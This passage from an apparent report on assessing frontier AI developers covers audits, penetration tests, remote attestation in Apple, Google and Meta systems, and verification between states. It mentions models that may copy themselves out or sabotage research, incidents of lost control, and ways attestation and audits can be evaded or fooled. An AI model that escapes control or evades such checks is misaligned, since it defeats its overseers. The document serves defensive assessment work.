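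Foreseeability depends on what OpenAI knew before July, so its later description of the attack as a "warning shot" proves little. In its public answers to the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills and a tendency to copy itself out or sabotage research "could plausibly succeed", and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards. These answers show that OpenAI knew of the general danger, but not that anyone knew about the weakness in this particular sandbox. Internal records could show whether anyone did.

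The suit also gives companies a new argument for secrecy. OpenAI disclosed the July attack, answered a voluntary survey and reported more than 80 losses of control to the state, and its critics can now use all of this against it. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. The answer is to leave companies worse off for hiding an incident than for reporting it, which SB 53 does only for the narrow class of incidents it covers. Courts and regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly.

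The fines requested in California may not change that calculation much. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer instead. The state's requests that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct could matter more.

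Outsiders may still learn little from a lawsuit. A judge can let the state read sensitive records while keeping them from the public, which is sensible when they describe an unpatched flaw, and many lawsuits settle before anyone presents the evidence in open court. In an assessment of OpenAI, the complaint would count as "stated", since it contains one side's assertions. An access log or firewall rule filed as an exhibit would count as "documented", but only for the systems and dates it covers.

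## Choosing between certificates, security tests and audits

Most people who need to check a developer's security can't sue for the records, so they have to rely on a certificate, a security test or an audit. These provide different information, and a developer will usually offer whichever it already has. A buyer or regulator should therefore write down what they need to find out before looking at the offer.

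| Question | Check that fits | Who sets the scope | Signs of a narrow scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the controls that protect our data work all year? | SOC 2 Type II report | The developer's management | The system description covers one product, or leaves out suppliers |
| Does the company manage security in an organised way? | ISO 27001 certificate | The developer | The certificate lists one office, team or service |
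| Can skilled people break into this system? | Penetration test | The developer, usually with the testers | Few targets, few days, many forbidden methods |
| Can someone achieve a particular goal, such as copying the weights? | Adversarial exercise | The developer and the testers | An easy-to-defend starting point, or whole routes ruled out |
| Can strangers find flaws in the public products? | Bug bounty | The developer | A short list of systems that qualify for rewards |
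| Does the board know whether controls work across the company? | Internal audit | The board, which approves the plan | No research systems in this year's plan |

### SOC 2 Type II

In a SOC 2 examination, the developer describes a system and its controls, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them. The accountant uses the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) from the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants. As arc42's *SOC 2* points out, the result is a report and not a certificate, so a "SOC 2 certified" badge on a website leaves out most of what a reader needs.

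A Type I report covers only whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type II report also covers whether they worked throughout a stated period, and it lists the accountant's tests and their results. According to KPMG, a SOC 2 report highlights any deviations, so the tests are worth reading even when the overall opinion is favourable. A SOC 3 report gives the opinion without the list of tests.

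A clean Type II report is good evidence that the controls the developer described worked during the period the report covers. It provides "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. The accountant judges the controls only against the developer's commitments to its customers and its requirements for the system. For example, a developer can get a clean report on its promise to encrypt customers' data without having committed to stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights.

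The developer could choose to include the weights. The AICPA counts public statements to customers among a company's commitments, so a developer that advertises two-person approval could ask its accountant to test that rule. A reader can then look for the rule in the list of tests.

Two clean reports may also cover different things. An examination can cover a whole company, one division, one function or one type of information. It can cover security alone or add other categories such as confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA suggests details to consider for each criterion, and revised them in 2022, but the accountant doesn't have to assess every detail.

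A developer that rents computers from a cloud provider can leave the provider's controls out of its SOC 2 report, an option called the carve-out method. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a document filed with the US Labor Department, contrasts this with a less familiar examination called SOC for Cybersecurity, which normally covers the whole company. Management is responsible for every control in the company's security programme, including those a supplier operates. The report is suitable for the general public, whereas only people who know the system may use a SOC 2 report. But SOC for Cybersecurity measures a company against its own objectives, the company can narrow the scope, and the report doesn't list the accountant's tests.

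### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for security management. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose controls, check them and correct what goes wrong. ISO (2022) explains that conformity means the organisation has put a system in place to manage its security risks. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* adds that this system "respects all the best practices and principles" in the standard. Conformity describes how a company manages security and does not guarantee results, because a well-managed company can still decide to accept a serious risk.

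The standard is strict about the process. An organisation can't claim conformity if it leaves out any of the main requirements, in clauses 4 to 10 (IEC, 2022). One requires top management to review the system at planned intervals (ANSI, *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*).

However, the organisation itself determines the boundaries of the system under clause 4.3, which the Cloud Security Alliance quotes. A developer could meet every requirement for its customer service while leaving the research cluster where it trains and stores models outside the boundary.

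The boundary of the certification appears on the certificate, often in a single sentence. The Statement of Applicability lists the controls the organisation uses and its reasons for leaving others out. According to IBM's *ISO 27001*, the company publishes its certificates but treats the statements as confidential and provides them on request. A buyer who has seen only the certificate doesn't know which controls the company left out.

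### What a clean sample allows

Accountants usually check only a sample of records. Suppose a developer made 2,000 changes to people's access in a year, and the accountant picks 25 at random and finds that all of them had the required approval. Up to about 11 per cent of the 2,000 changes could still have lacked approval, by the same calculation as for attacks that never succeed.

| Changes checked | Failures found | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) | Unapproved changes at that rate, out of 2,000 |
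|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% | About 225 |
| 60 | 0 | 5% | About 100 |
| 60 | 1 | 8% | About 150 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | About 20 |

These bounds hold only if the accountant draws the sample at random from a complete list. A list of access requests leaves out anyone who got access without making a request.

A failure rate of 5 per cent might be tolerable for access to the staff calendar, but a single mistake in access to model weights could be enough for an irreversible theft. If exactly one of the 2,000 changes gave the wrong person access to the weights, a random sample of 60 would include it only 3 per cent of the time. The accountant would have to check 1,900 changes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

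Rare but catastrophic failures therefore need targeted tests as well. An assessor can list every account that can currently read the weights and compare the list with the approvals. This check can be automated, so it may be quicker than sampling, and it also catches accounts that bypassed the approval process. The assessor can then try to get around the rule, for example by using an automated account or restoring the weights from a backup. Targeted tests don't reveal the overall failure rate, so the random sample is still useful for judging whether staff generally follow the rule.

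### Tests that try to break in

Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission and report how they did it. Brundage and colleagues argue that such testing often assesses security better than a checklist, because testers look for failures nobody expected and combine small weaknesses into a serious one. Testers and owners can also fix problems together during the test, so the result doesn't have to be a single pass or fail.

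A clean result on a security test means that the testers found no way in with the time and access they had. Four people who spent three weeks on the public website may never have touched the machines that store model weights. The test report should give the targets, the number of testers, the days they worked, the access they started with and the methods they couldn't use. A customer who receives only a letter confirming that a test took place can't tell what was tested or how thoroughly.

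In an adversarial exercise with a stated goal, the testers try to achieve one outcome by any permitted route. The goal might be to remove a marked dummy file from the store that holds the model weights without the security team noticing. If they fail, the exercise provides better evidence about weight theft than an ordinary penetration test does, because it tests access controls, monitoring and staff together. It provides weaker evidence about everything else, since the testers ignore flaws that don't help them reach the goal.

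The rules of a security test usually forbid some things a real thief would do, such as threatening an employee's family. The organisers can partly make up for this by giving the testers a researcher's account at the start, as if a bribe or threat had already worked. If the testers start from outside with no account, the danger from insiders goes largely untested.

Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws. They run continuously and attract people the developer would not have thought to hire. But a year without serious reports could mean that the product has few flaws, or that the reward was too small to interest anyone skilled. The number of valid reports and the time taken to fix them are more informative. Bounties also cover mainly what outsiders can reach, which excludes a well-isolated research cluster. A foreign intelligence service that found a flaw would have little reason to report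 it for a reward.

### Internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could use internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. The board approves the audit plan, and the auditors should have unrestricted access to internal information. A company may hire an outside firm to do some or all of the work. The auditors could examine access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about these systems to stay valid longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because access controls change more slowly than the techniques for attacking models.

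A clean internal audit can reassure the board about the systems it covered, but it does less to reassure outsiders, who rarely see the report. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself. It can still save an outside assessor a lot of time, because a list of what the internal auditors examined and which of their findings remain open shows the assessor where to look first.

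### State attackers and research clusters

None of these checks tests resistance to a state attacker unless someone designs it to, and even then the testers are a poor substitute for a state. RAND's top class of attacker is 1,000 people working for several years. If five testers copy the weights in six weeks, a state almost certainly could too, but a state might still succeed where the testers fail.

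Every check except bug bounties can easily cover the research clusters that hold model weights, but none has to. Gomez and colleagues note that developers typically display their ISO and SOC 2 credentials in online "trust centers", but they found little evidence that outside assurance extends to controls across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may protect its public service well but leave its training machines or stored weights comparatively exposed. They report that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. Readers should therefore assume that a certificate covers only the product until they see a scope statement that includes the clusters.

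### Audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits to close this gap. By their definition, an outside party rigorously verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to information that isn't public. The proposal covers developers of general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

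The audit should consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. An auditor might examine the best-known product and miss a riskier internal model, or approve settings that the developer changes a week later. Components that are safe separately may also be unsafe when combined. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change.

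The table compares their four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an ordinary interface, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | The system under audit has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
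| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Practice matches policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including full access to all models; continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
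| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They accept that some other fields wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit, but argue that it adds meaningful evidence to a company's self-assessment.

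Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies, whose systems will probably pose the greatest risks first, to aim for AAL-2 soon. Its main advantage is that auditors base their conclusions on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. For example, they repeat some of the company's internal tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. In January 2026, the researchers expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

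The level alone doesn't show what the auditor examined. For example, an AAL-2 audit of safeguards against biological weapons could leave out weight security. An AAL-1 audit is poorly suited to questions about theft because it covers one system for a short time and provides little information about the rest of the company. A high level means the auditor can be very confident in a conclusion, including the conclusion that the developer's security is bad.

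### Objections to the proposal

Audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year. The developer's staff must also spend time answering questions. Brundage and colleagues respond that nobody should pay for more assurance than a decision needs, and that automation could lower the price, although rising stakes might cancel out the savings. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Training GPT-4 alone cost $78 million by the estimate RAND used, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost little more than 1 per cent of that. The objection is stronger for a small developer with a model just inside the one-year limit. Careful companies could also lose ground if they pay for audits and their rivals don't, which is one reason Brundage and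 colleagues want the whole industry to take part.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Few people understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and many of those who do own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and have other team members disclose theirs. They also suggest that lead auditors hire specialists for each part of the work, that a new accreditation scheme train more people, including academics, and that the law protect auditors who act in good faith.

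Security is the easiest part of an audit to staff because penetration testers already exist. But other professions often consider an auditor too dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, and a firm with only a handful of possible frontier clients may be unable to stay below that threshold. Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how many audits existing firms could do. They want someone to fund that research, and they warn that demanding more audits than firms can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners. A government should therefore find out how many audits firms can do before it sets a deadline for compulsory ones.

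Another objection is that auditors have no settled standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues agree that no accepted set of criteria is detailed enough, and they propose fixing the goals of an audit while letting the methods change as AI does. Auditors can also start with verification, which needs no outside standard because it tests whether the developer's own claims are true, though those claims must be precise enough to check.

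The most worrying objection is that audits could become a formality, with auditors ticking boxes for clients who can take their business elsewhere. There are signs that this can happen with SOC 2. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes a whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a compliance start-up, produced fraudulent audit reports and invented evidence of controls. Delve disputes parts of this account. The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page says the organisation is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

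Brundage and colleagues illustrate this danger with Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in scandal despite having auditors. They propose an oversight body, like the one for auditors of listed American companies, that would inspect audits and withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own methods, and they call for research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. These remedies are sensible, but the oversight body would need new laws. Until it exists, customers, investors and insurers have to hold auditors to account, so readers have to find out for themselves who paid the auditor and who picked the samples.

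Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to want independent estimates of the costs and dates, though it doesn't undermine the argument.

### Two worked choices

#### A company buying an AI service

In November 2026 a payroll company wants to send employees' records to a hosted model and use the model developer's new agent to answer employees' questions. The developer offers a SOC 2 Type II report covering January to June, an ISO 27001 certificate and a link to its bug bounty.

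The company has two questions. Will the developer keep the records confidential, and could someone trick the agent into revealing them?

The SOC 2 report suits the question about confidentiality if the company reads it carefully. Mondaq suggests asking what the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. The system description covers the hosted model, but the developer launched the agent in August, after the period the report covers. The report leaves out the cloud provider, so the company asks for that provider's report too. According to the developer's report, 2 of 25 former employees also kept their access for longer than the rules allow. The developer shows that both accounts went unused and that it now closes accounts automatically.

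That still leaves the months since June uncovered. The developer can write a letter saying that nothing important has changed, but this is only its own claim. The letter may be acceptable for a few months if the next report is due soon. The ISO certificate adds a little reassurance if its scope includes the hosted service. The bug bounty adds almost nothing to this decision.

The company can't answer the question about the agent from any of these documents. It should ask for the results of a penetration test that covered the agent, then plant instructions in dummy payroll records to see whether the agent leaks the records. A newer option that may eventually help is a certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created it and call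 it the first comprehensive, independent review of its kind. The company should ask what the certification tests before relying on it.

Paying $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would make no sense for this customer. It can start using the hosted model now and wait for the test results before turning on the agent.

#### A regulator asking whether weights are safe from theft

The regulator's question is incomplete until it specifies the thief. Suppose it wants to know about criminal groups and about states.

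The developer's SOC 2 report and ISO certificate are useful background, but they probably cover its products. The regulator needs an audit of information security with at least AAL-2 access, and the scope must include research clusters, backups, and copies on partners' premises. The auditors should search the storage systems themselves to check that the developer's list of copies is complete. They should also ask for the internal auditors' open findings and compare every account that can read the weights with the record of approvals.

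The regulator should then commission ten experienced testers to spend three months trying to get a dummy file out of a research cluster, starting with an ordinary researcher's account. The dummy file should be as large as the real weights, because a small one could get out without reaching a limit on outgoing data that would slow a real theft.

If the testers succeed, the weights aren't safe from either kind of thief, and the regulator can order repairs before the audit ends. If they fail and the audit finds no serious gaps, the regulator has fairly good evidence that the weights are safe from criminal groups, since the team was about the size of a crime syndicate on RAND's scale.

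It still can't conclude that the weights are safe from theft by a state. Intelligence agencies could help by telling the auditors which methods states use, and the auditors could compare the developer's controls with RAND's lists for its two highest security levels. The conclusion would still rest on judgement, as the lists do. If that leaves too much risk, the regulator could order the developer to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them, which would give anyone fewer opportunities to steal them.

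## Checking a running system by remote attestation

A developer can replace the software on its servers the day after an audit without customers noticing. Remote attestation addresses this problem with a signed hardware report that lets a distant party check which software a machine is running. A customer's device can request a report every time it connects.

So far, the leading companies have used remote attestation mainly to protect the data people send to a model. Apple, Google and Meta all run AI features for phones on servers, and promise that even their own staff can't read the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that outsiders normally can't check such a promise, because a new version of the service could start recording sensitive data and no researcher could detect it.

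### How attestation works

The software runs in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group, explain that this keeps out even the software that manages the machine. Designs vary, but the usual steps are:

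1. The chip maker gives each processor a signing key, and issues certificates that let anyone recognise a signature made with it.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, a short code that changes if the software does.
3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
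4. The client, such as a customer's phone, sends a fresh random number.
5. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the public key and the random number.
6. The client checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with a published one.
7. If they all match, the client encrypts its data with the public key and sends it.

Meta originally left the random number out of the system that runs AI features for WhatsApp, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have copied its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown the same report to every later client. Meta fixed this before launch by tying each report to a single connection.

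### Public logs and reproducible builds

A matching hash shows that the server is running a program on the published list. The client still needs evidence that the operator can't secretly change the list and that somebody has examined the programs on it.

An append-only log guards against secret changes to the software. The operator can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without detection. The operator regularly publishes a hash of all the entries so far. If it later changes an old entry, the new hashes will be inconsistent with the earlier ones, and anyone who kept an earlier hash can prove it. The operator can still write a special version of the software to spy on one customer, but it has to enter that version in a log that everyone can read. This works only if outsiders compare the hashes they receive, since otherwise the operator could show that customer a separate log.

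Nobody can turn a hash back into software. If the operator publishes only hashes, outsiders can tell that a program has changed, but they need the program itself to find out whether it now copies every prompt to a disk.

The operator can publish the finished program files. Researchers can hash these files to confirm that they match the log, but working out what the programs do is slow. Source code is easier to read, but researchers then need to know that the running program came from that code. A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. But builds often differ in small ways, for example because the compiler inserts the date. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

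### An operator changes the logging code

Suppose a company summarises customers' messages in an enclave. Version 12 of its software records only the length of each message, and its hash begins 4f9a. An engineer adds a line that also saves the message's text, and the new hash begins c27e.

If the company runs this version without publishing it, the customer's phone receives a report containing c27e, finds no matching entry in the log, and shows an error instead of sending anything. The company can't forge a report containing 4f9a because it doesn't have the processor's signing key.

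If the company first publishes the altered software as version 13, the phone finds c27e in the log and sends the message as usual. The company saves the message, and the customer notices nothing. A researcher might still read version 13 and raise the alarm, but that is the only protection left, and the researcher might have to wait for the software. Apple, for example, promises to release each version within 90 days of its log entry or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A bad version could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could inspect it, though Apple couldn't remove the evidence afterwards.

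There are also ways to save the messages without changing the hash.

| What the company does | Hash | What the phone does | How outsiders could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the code without publishing it | New, not in the log | Sends nothing | Customers complain of errors |
| Alters the code and publishes it | New, in the log | Sends the message | By reading the new version |
| Changes a setting that the software loads after the processor calculates the hash | Unchanged | Sends the message | By noticing that the published software accepts such settings |
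| Makes the phone app send a second copy elsewhere | Unchanged | Sends the message | By inspecting the app |

Meta's system had a flaw of the kind in the third row. Trail of Bits found that the system loaded some settings after calculating the hash. A malicious employee could have used one of those settings to make the enclave run extra code, and the attestation report would still have looked valid. Meta now checks those settings strictly and rejects the dangerous ones.

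### Apple, Google and Meta

#### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones check the log and encrypt a request only to servers whose hash matches a published release. Apple publishes the program files for every version it uses and some of the source code most important for security. It also supplies software that lets researchers run a slightly modified copy of a server on a Mac.

Apple designed the servers without remote login or general-purpose logging, so engineers can't look at customers' data even during an outage. Only records in a pre-approved format can leave the servers. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker who has taken over one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it.

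A researcher has since used Apple's tools to find a serious flaw. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who controlled a server's configuration could have written files with full privileges during startup, and sent the server's logs to an outside machine. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. One check that might have prevented the attack was an empty function in Apple's published source code. The researcher was working on a virtual copy, so the finding isn't evidence that anyone attacked a live server. But the flaw was in the software Apple published, so a customer couldn't have detected it by checking that the hash matched.

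At first, the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, a setup no other developer could copy. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) also pointed out that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys, which limited what attestation could guarantee to users. Users had to trust the same company to run the service and to sign the reports about it.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA, Intel and Google chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that attestation of any component that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent chip vendors, so stealing one vendor's keys isn't enough to forge a report. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware it uses. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer, so an assessor should ask whether it has finished.

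Much of this newer design is available to others. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Google released open-source tools that let any customer encrypt prompts all the way to an enclave. The ledger is harder to copy, because an ordinary customer probably can't persuade a cloud provider to let it track every machine. InfoQ reports that no other cloud customer does this tracking. Apple still runs its original servers as well.

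#### Private AI Compute

Google's system depends on the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, although the servers that pass requests to them use AMD processors that anyone can buy. In the version that NCC Group reviewed in 2025, the user's phone trusted a key held in Google's key store, which would decrypt data only for a server that another Google system, Borg Prime, had approved. Borg Prime checked the attestation report, so the phone relied on Google to check Google's servers instead of comparing a hash with a public log.

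Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gave strong protection against a rogue administrator, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could have made Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied users' data. At the time, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the software. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) said the company published hashes of its programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

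Even the auditors' access was limited. NCC Group's consultants watched on a shared screen while Google crashed the programs to check that a crash wouldn't save users' data to a file. They had to trust that the output of Google's tools was accurate. The consultants also checked over 370 connections to other Google services, but only lightly and with little background information.

Google may have removed the main limitation since then. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reported in September that Google had published the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof public record of its server software. Phones will be able to check the software before sending data. An assessor should check whether they now do so, and whether outsiders can get the software as well as its hashes.

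Google also plans to let the system remember users' information between tasks, encrypted with keys held only on the users' devices. Until now the system has erased everything when a task ended, so a later, compromised version of the software would have found no data from earlier tasks to steal. With memory, a phone that accepts a compromised version could expose months of stored information at once, which makes it more important for outsiders to inspect each version quickly.

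#### Private Processing

Meta's system for WhatsApp runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA AI chips, which other developers can get. It is the most useful of the three systems for a developer planning its own, partly because two firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, have published detailed reviews of it. NCC Group made 21 findings and Trail of Bits made 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its findings as high severity.

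One of the flaws was in how WhatsApp checked that the processor had AMD's latest security fixes. It read the version number from a report produced by the processor's built-in software, so an attacker who had compromised an old version of that software could report a newer number. Meta now takes the number from a certificate signed by AMD. Another flaw was that the processor's hash didn't include the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, so an attacker could have added a fake device that read the enclave's memory.

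Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four, and left eight unfixed. Those eight were all of low or informational severity, and Meta's reasons for leaving them are in the audit report. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta had built the system, not from the basic idea of enclaves, and expects other developers to make the same mistakes.

NCC Group's review of Google's system reported 11 findings, none rated above medium, but it left out the AMD platform. At Meta, the problems with the version number and the hardware tables were both on that platform, so the review would not have covered similar flaws at Google. The findings therefore don't show that Google's system was safer than Meta's.

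| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips, or NVIDIA, Intel and Google chips at Google | Google's own AI chips, with AMD processors | AMD processors and NVIDIA AI chips |
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device | Google's own systems in 2025; the user's device under the new design | The WhatsApp app |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production version, some source code, a virtual server | Hashes and an audit summary in 2025; a new public record since September 2026 | Audit reports and a log of approved servers; software still hard to reproduce |

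### Private tests on private weights

Enclaves could also help with audits, where an assessor wants to keep its test questions from the developer and the developer wants to keep its weights secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in an enclave that accepts only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets.

For example, the assessor might have 1,000 questions about biological weapons and want to know how many the model answers. The assessor and the developer first agree on a short program that runs the questions through the model, scores the answers and outputs the total. They both read the program and calculate its hash. The enclave starts the program, and each side requests an attestation report. If the hash in the report matches the one they calculated, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the assessor sends the encrypted questions.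 The program runs, releases the total and erases everything else.

The agreed output limits how much can leak. A number from 0 to 1,000 carries less than 10 bits of information, so a malicious program would need about 800 billion runs to leak a terabyte of weights. If the program releases the model's full answers, the assessor learns much more, but anyone else who sees them may be able to guess the questions. The two sides should therefore agree on both what the results contain and who receives them.

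The developer can read the program but not the questions, so the program must treat the questions purely as text and never run anything in the file. Otherwise, the assessor could hide instructions there that copy the weights. Letting unchecked input run as code is the same mistake Meta made with its settings.

The report can also include a hash of the weights and of the safeguards around the model. If the developer's public service provides attestation too, the assessor can compare the hashes and confirm that it tested the model customers use, which it couldn't do with an ordinary test through the developer's servers.

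Some evaluations won't fit this arrangement because people have to see the answers to judge them. A test of hacking skills needs several target machines, which would all have to run inside the enclave or in a sandbox that both sides trust. If the enclave is in the developer's building, the developer can also physically tamper with the machine that is supposed to protect the assessor's questions.

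### What attestation leaves unchecked

Attestation always requires trusting the chip maker. In practice, the model has to process unencrypted data on some chip, and whoever designs that chip could add a hidden way to copy the data. In theory, a model could process data without ever decrypting it, but Anderson and colleagues say the known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow. Requiring signatures from two vendors makes attestation reports harder to forge but doesn't remove the need to trust the chip that runs the model.

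A machine's owner can also attack the hardware. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have recently published such attacks on both AMD and Intel processors. Attestation therefore needs ordinary physical security as well. Apple photographs the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing the servers, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the servers arrive at the data centre.

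People run those checks, and an audit can show whether they followed the rules, which an attestation report can't. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) includes a report by the accountants Ernst & Young, who examined how Apple prepared these servers for use during the year to July 2025.

Attestation also covers only the machines in the scheme. A developer could provide perfect reports for every server that answers customers while keeping another copy of the weights on a research cluster that provides none. Systems like Apple's protect customers' data from the operator, but they aren't evidence that the operator's weights are safe from theft. A developer could use attestation to help protect its weights by releasing the key to them only to machines running approved software. It would still need other controls, such as limits on outgoing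 data.

Some information about users leaks even when the system works as intended. NCC Group found that an observer could estimate the length of a message sent to Google's system from its encrypted size. Google could also match a request to a user by its timing if that person was the only one using the system at that moment, though this is much harder when there are many users.

Governments may be able to force companies to cooperate. Anderson and colleagues considered a scenario in which a court orders Google and its relay provider to work together to identify a user, and thought public attestation would probably make this detectable. InfoQ quotes an engineer, Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if Google must obey a government request that Apple would have fought. If Apple's design works as described, Google has no readable data to hand over. A government could still order Apple to approve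 a modified version of the system, but Apple would have to enter it in the public log before Apple's phones would accept it.

### Verification between states

A government that wants to know whether a rival protects its model weights has a harder problem than a customer or auditor. The rival owns the machines and can spend years trying to extract a signing key from a chip. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against such an opponent. Either government may also distrust every chip made in the other's territory.

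One proposal is to add a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could record what the chip holds in memory and control which other chips it connects to. The people who proposed it thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

The governments would also need a list of all the relevant chips, because a rival could keep copies of the weights on machines it hadn't declared. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. Alternatively, servers in known places could time how long each chip takes to return a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A government that extracted the chip's key could defeat this by putting the key in another device near the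 server.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest physically limiting the connections out of groups of, for example, 128 chips. The limit would allow enough data for a model's answers but not enough for the chips to join a large training run elsewhere. It would also slow theft of the weights, if inspectors could confirm there were no other connections.

None of this equipment would reveal that an official had ordered an engineer to make an extra copy of the weights before they reached the monitored building. Scher and Thiergart recommend verifying claims about people's conduct through interviews and whistleblower programmes, which states have used to check on each other before.

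## Setting access and publication terms for outside assessors

An interview can reveal an order that no hardware report would record, but only if the assessor can choose whom to question and publish the answers. Developers and assessors agree on these terms before the work starts. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company and can use some of its internal systems.

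The terms of an agreement can change what an assessor finds. Suppose a developer claims that since 1 May nobody has been able to read its weights without a second person's approval. The developer doesn't realise that an automated account reads the weights every night to back them up, and that ten engineers can log in to it. Depending on the agreement, an assessor might discover this within a week or never.

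### The 2026 agreements

In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

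METR has the most access of any assessor so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Over the previous year METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but mainly by judging documents that Anthropic had written. An embedded team can also look for problems that Anthropic left out because it didn't know about them, such as the contractor platforms missing from its February report.

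OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Arrangement | Subject and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
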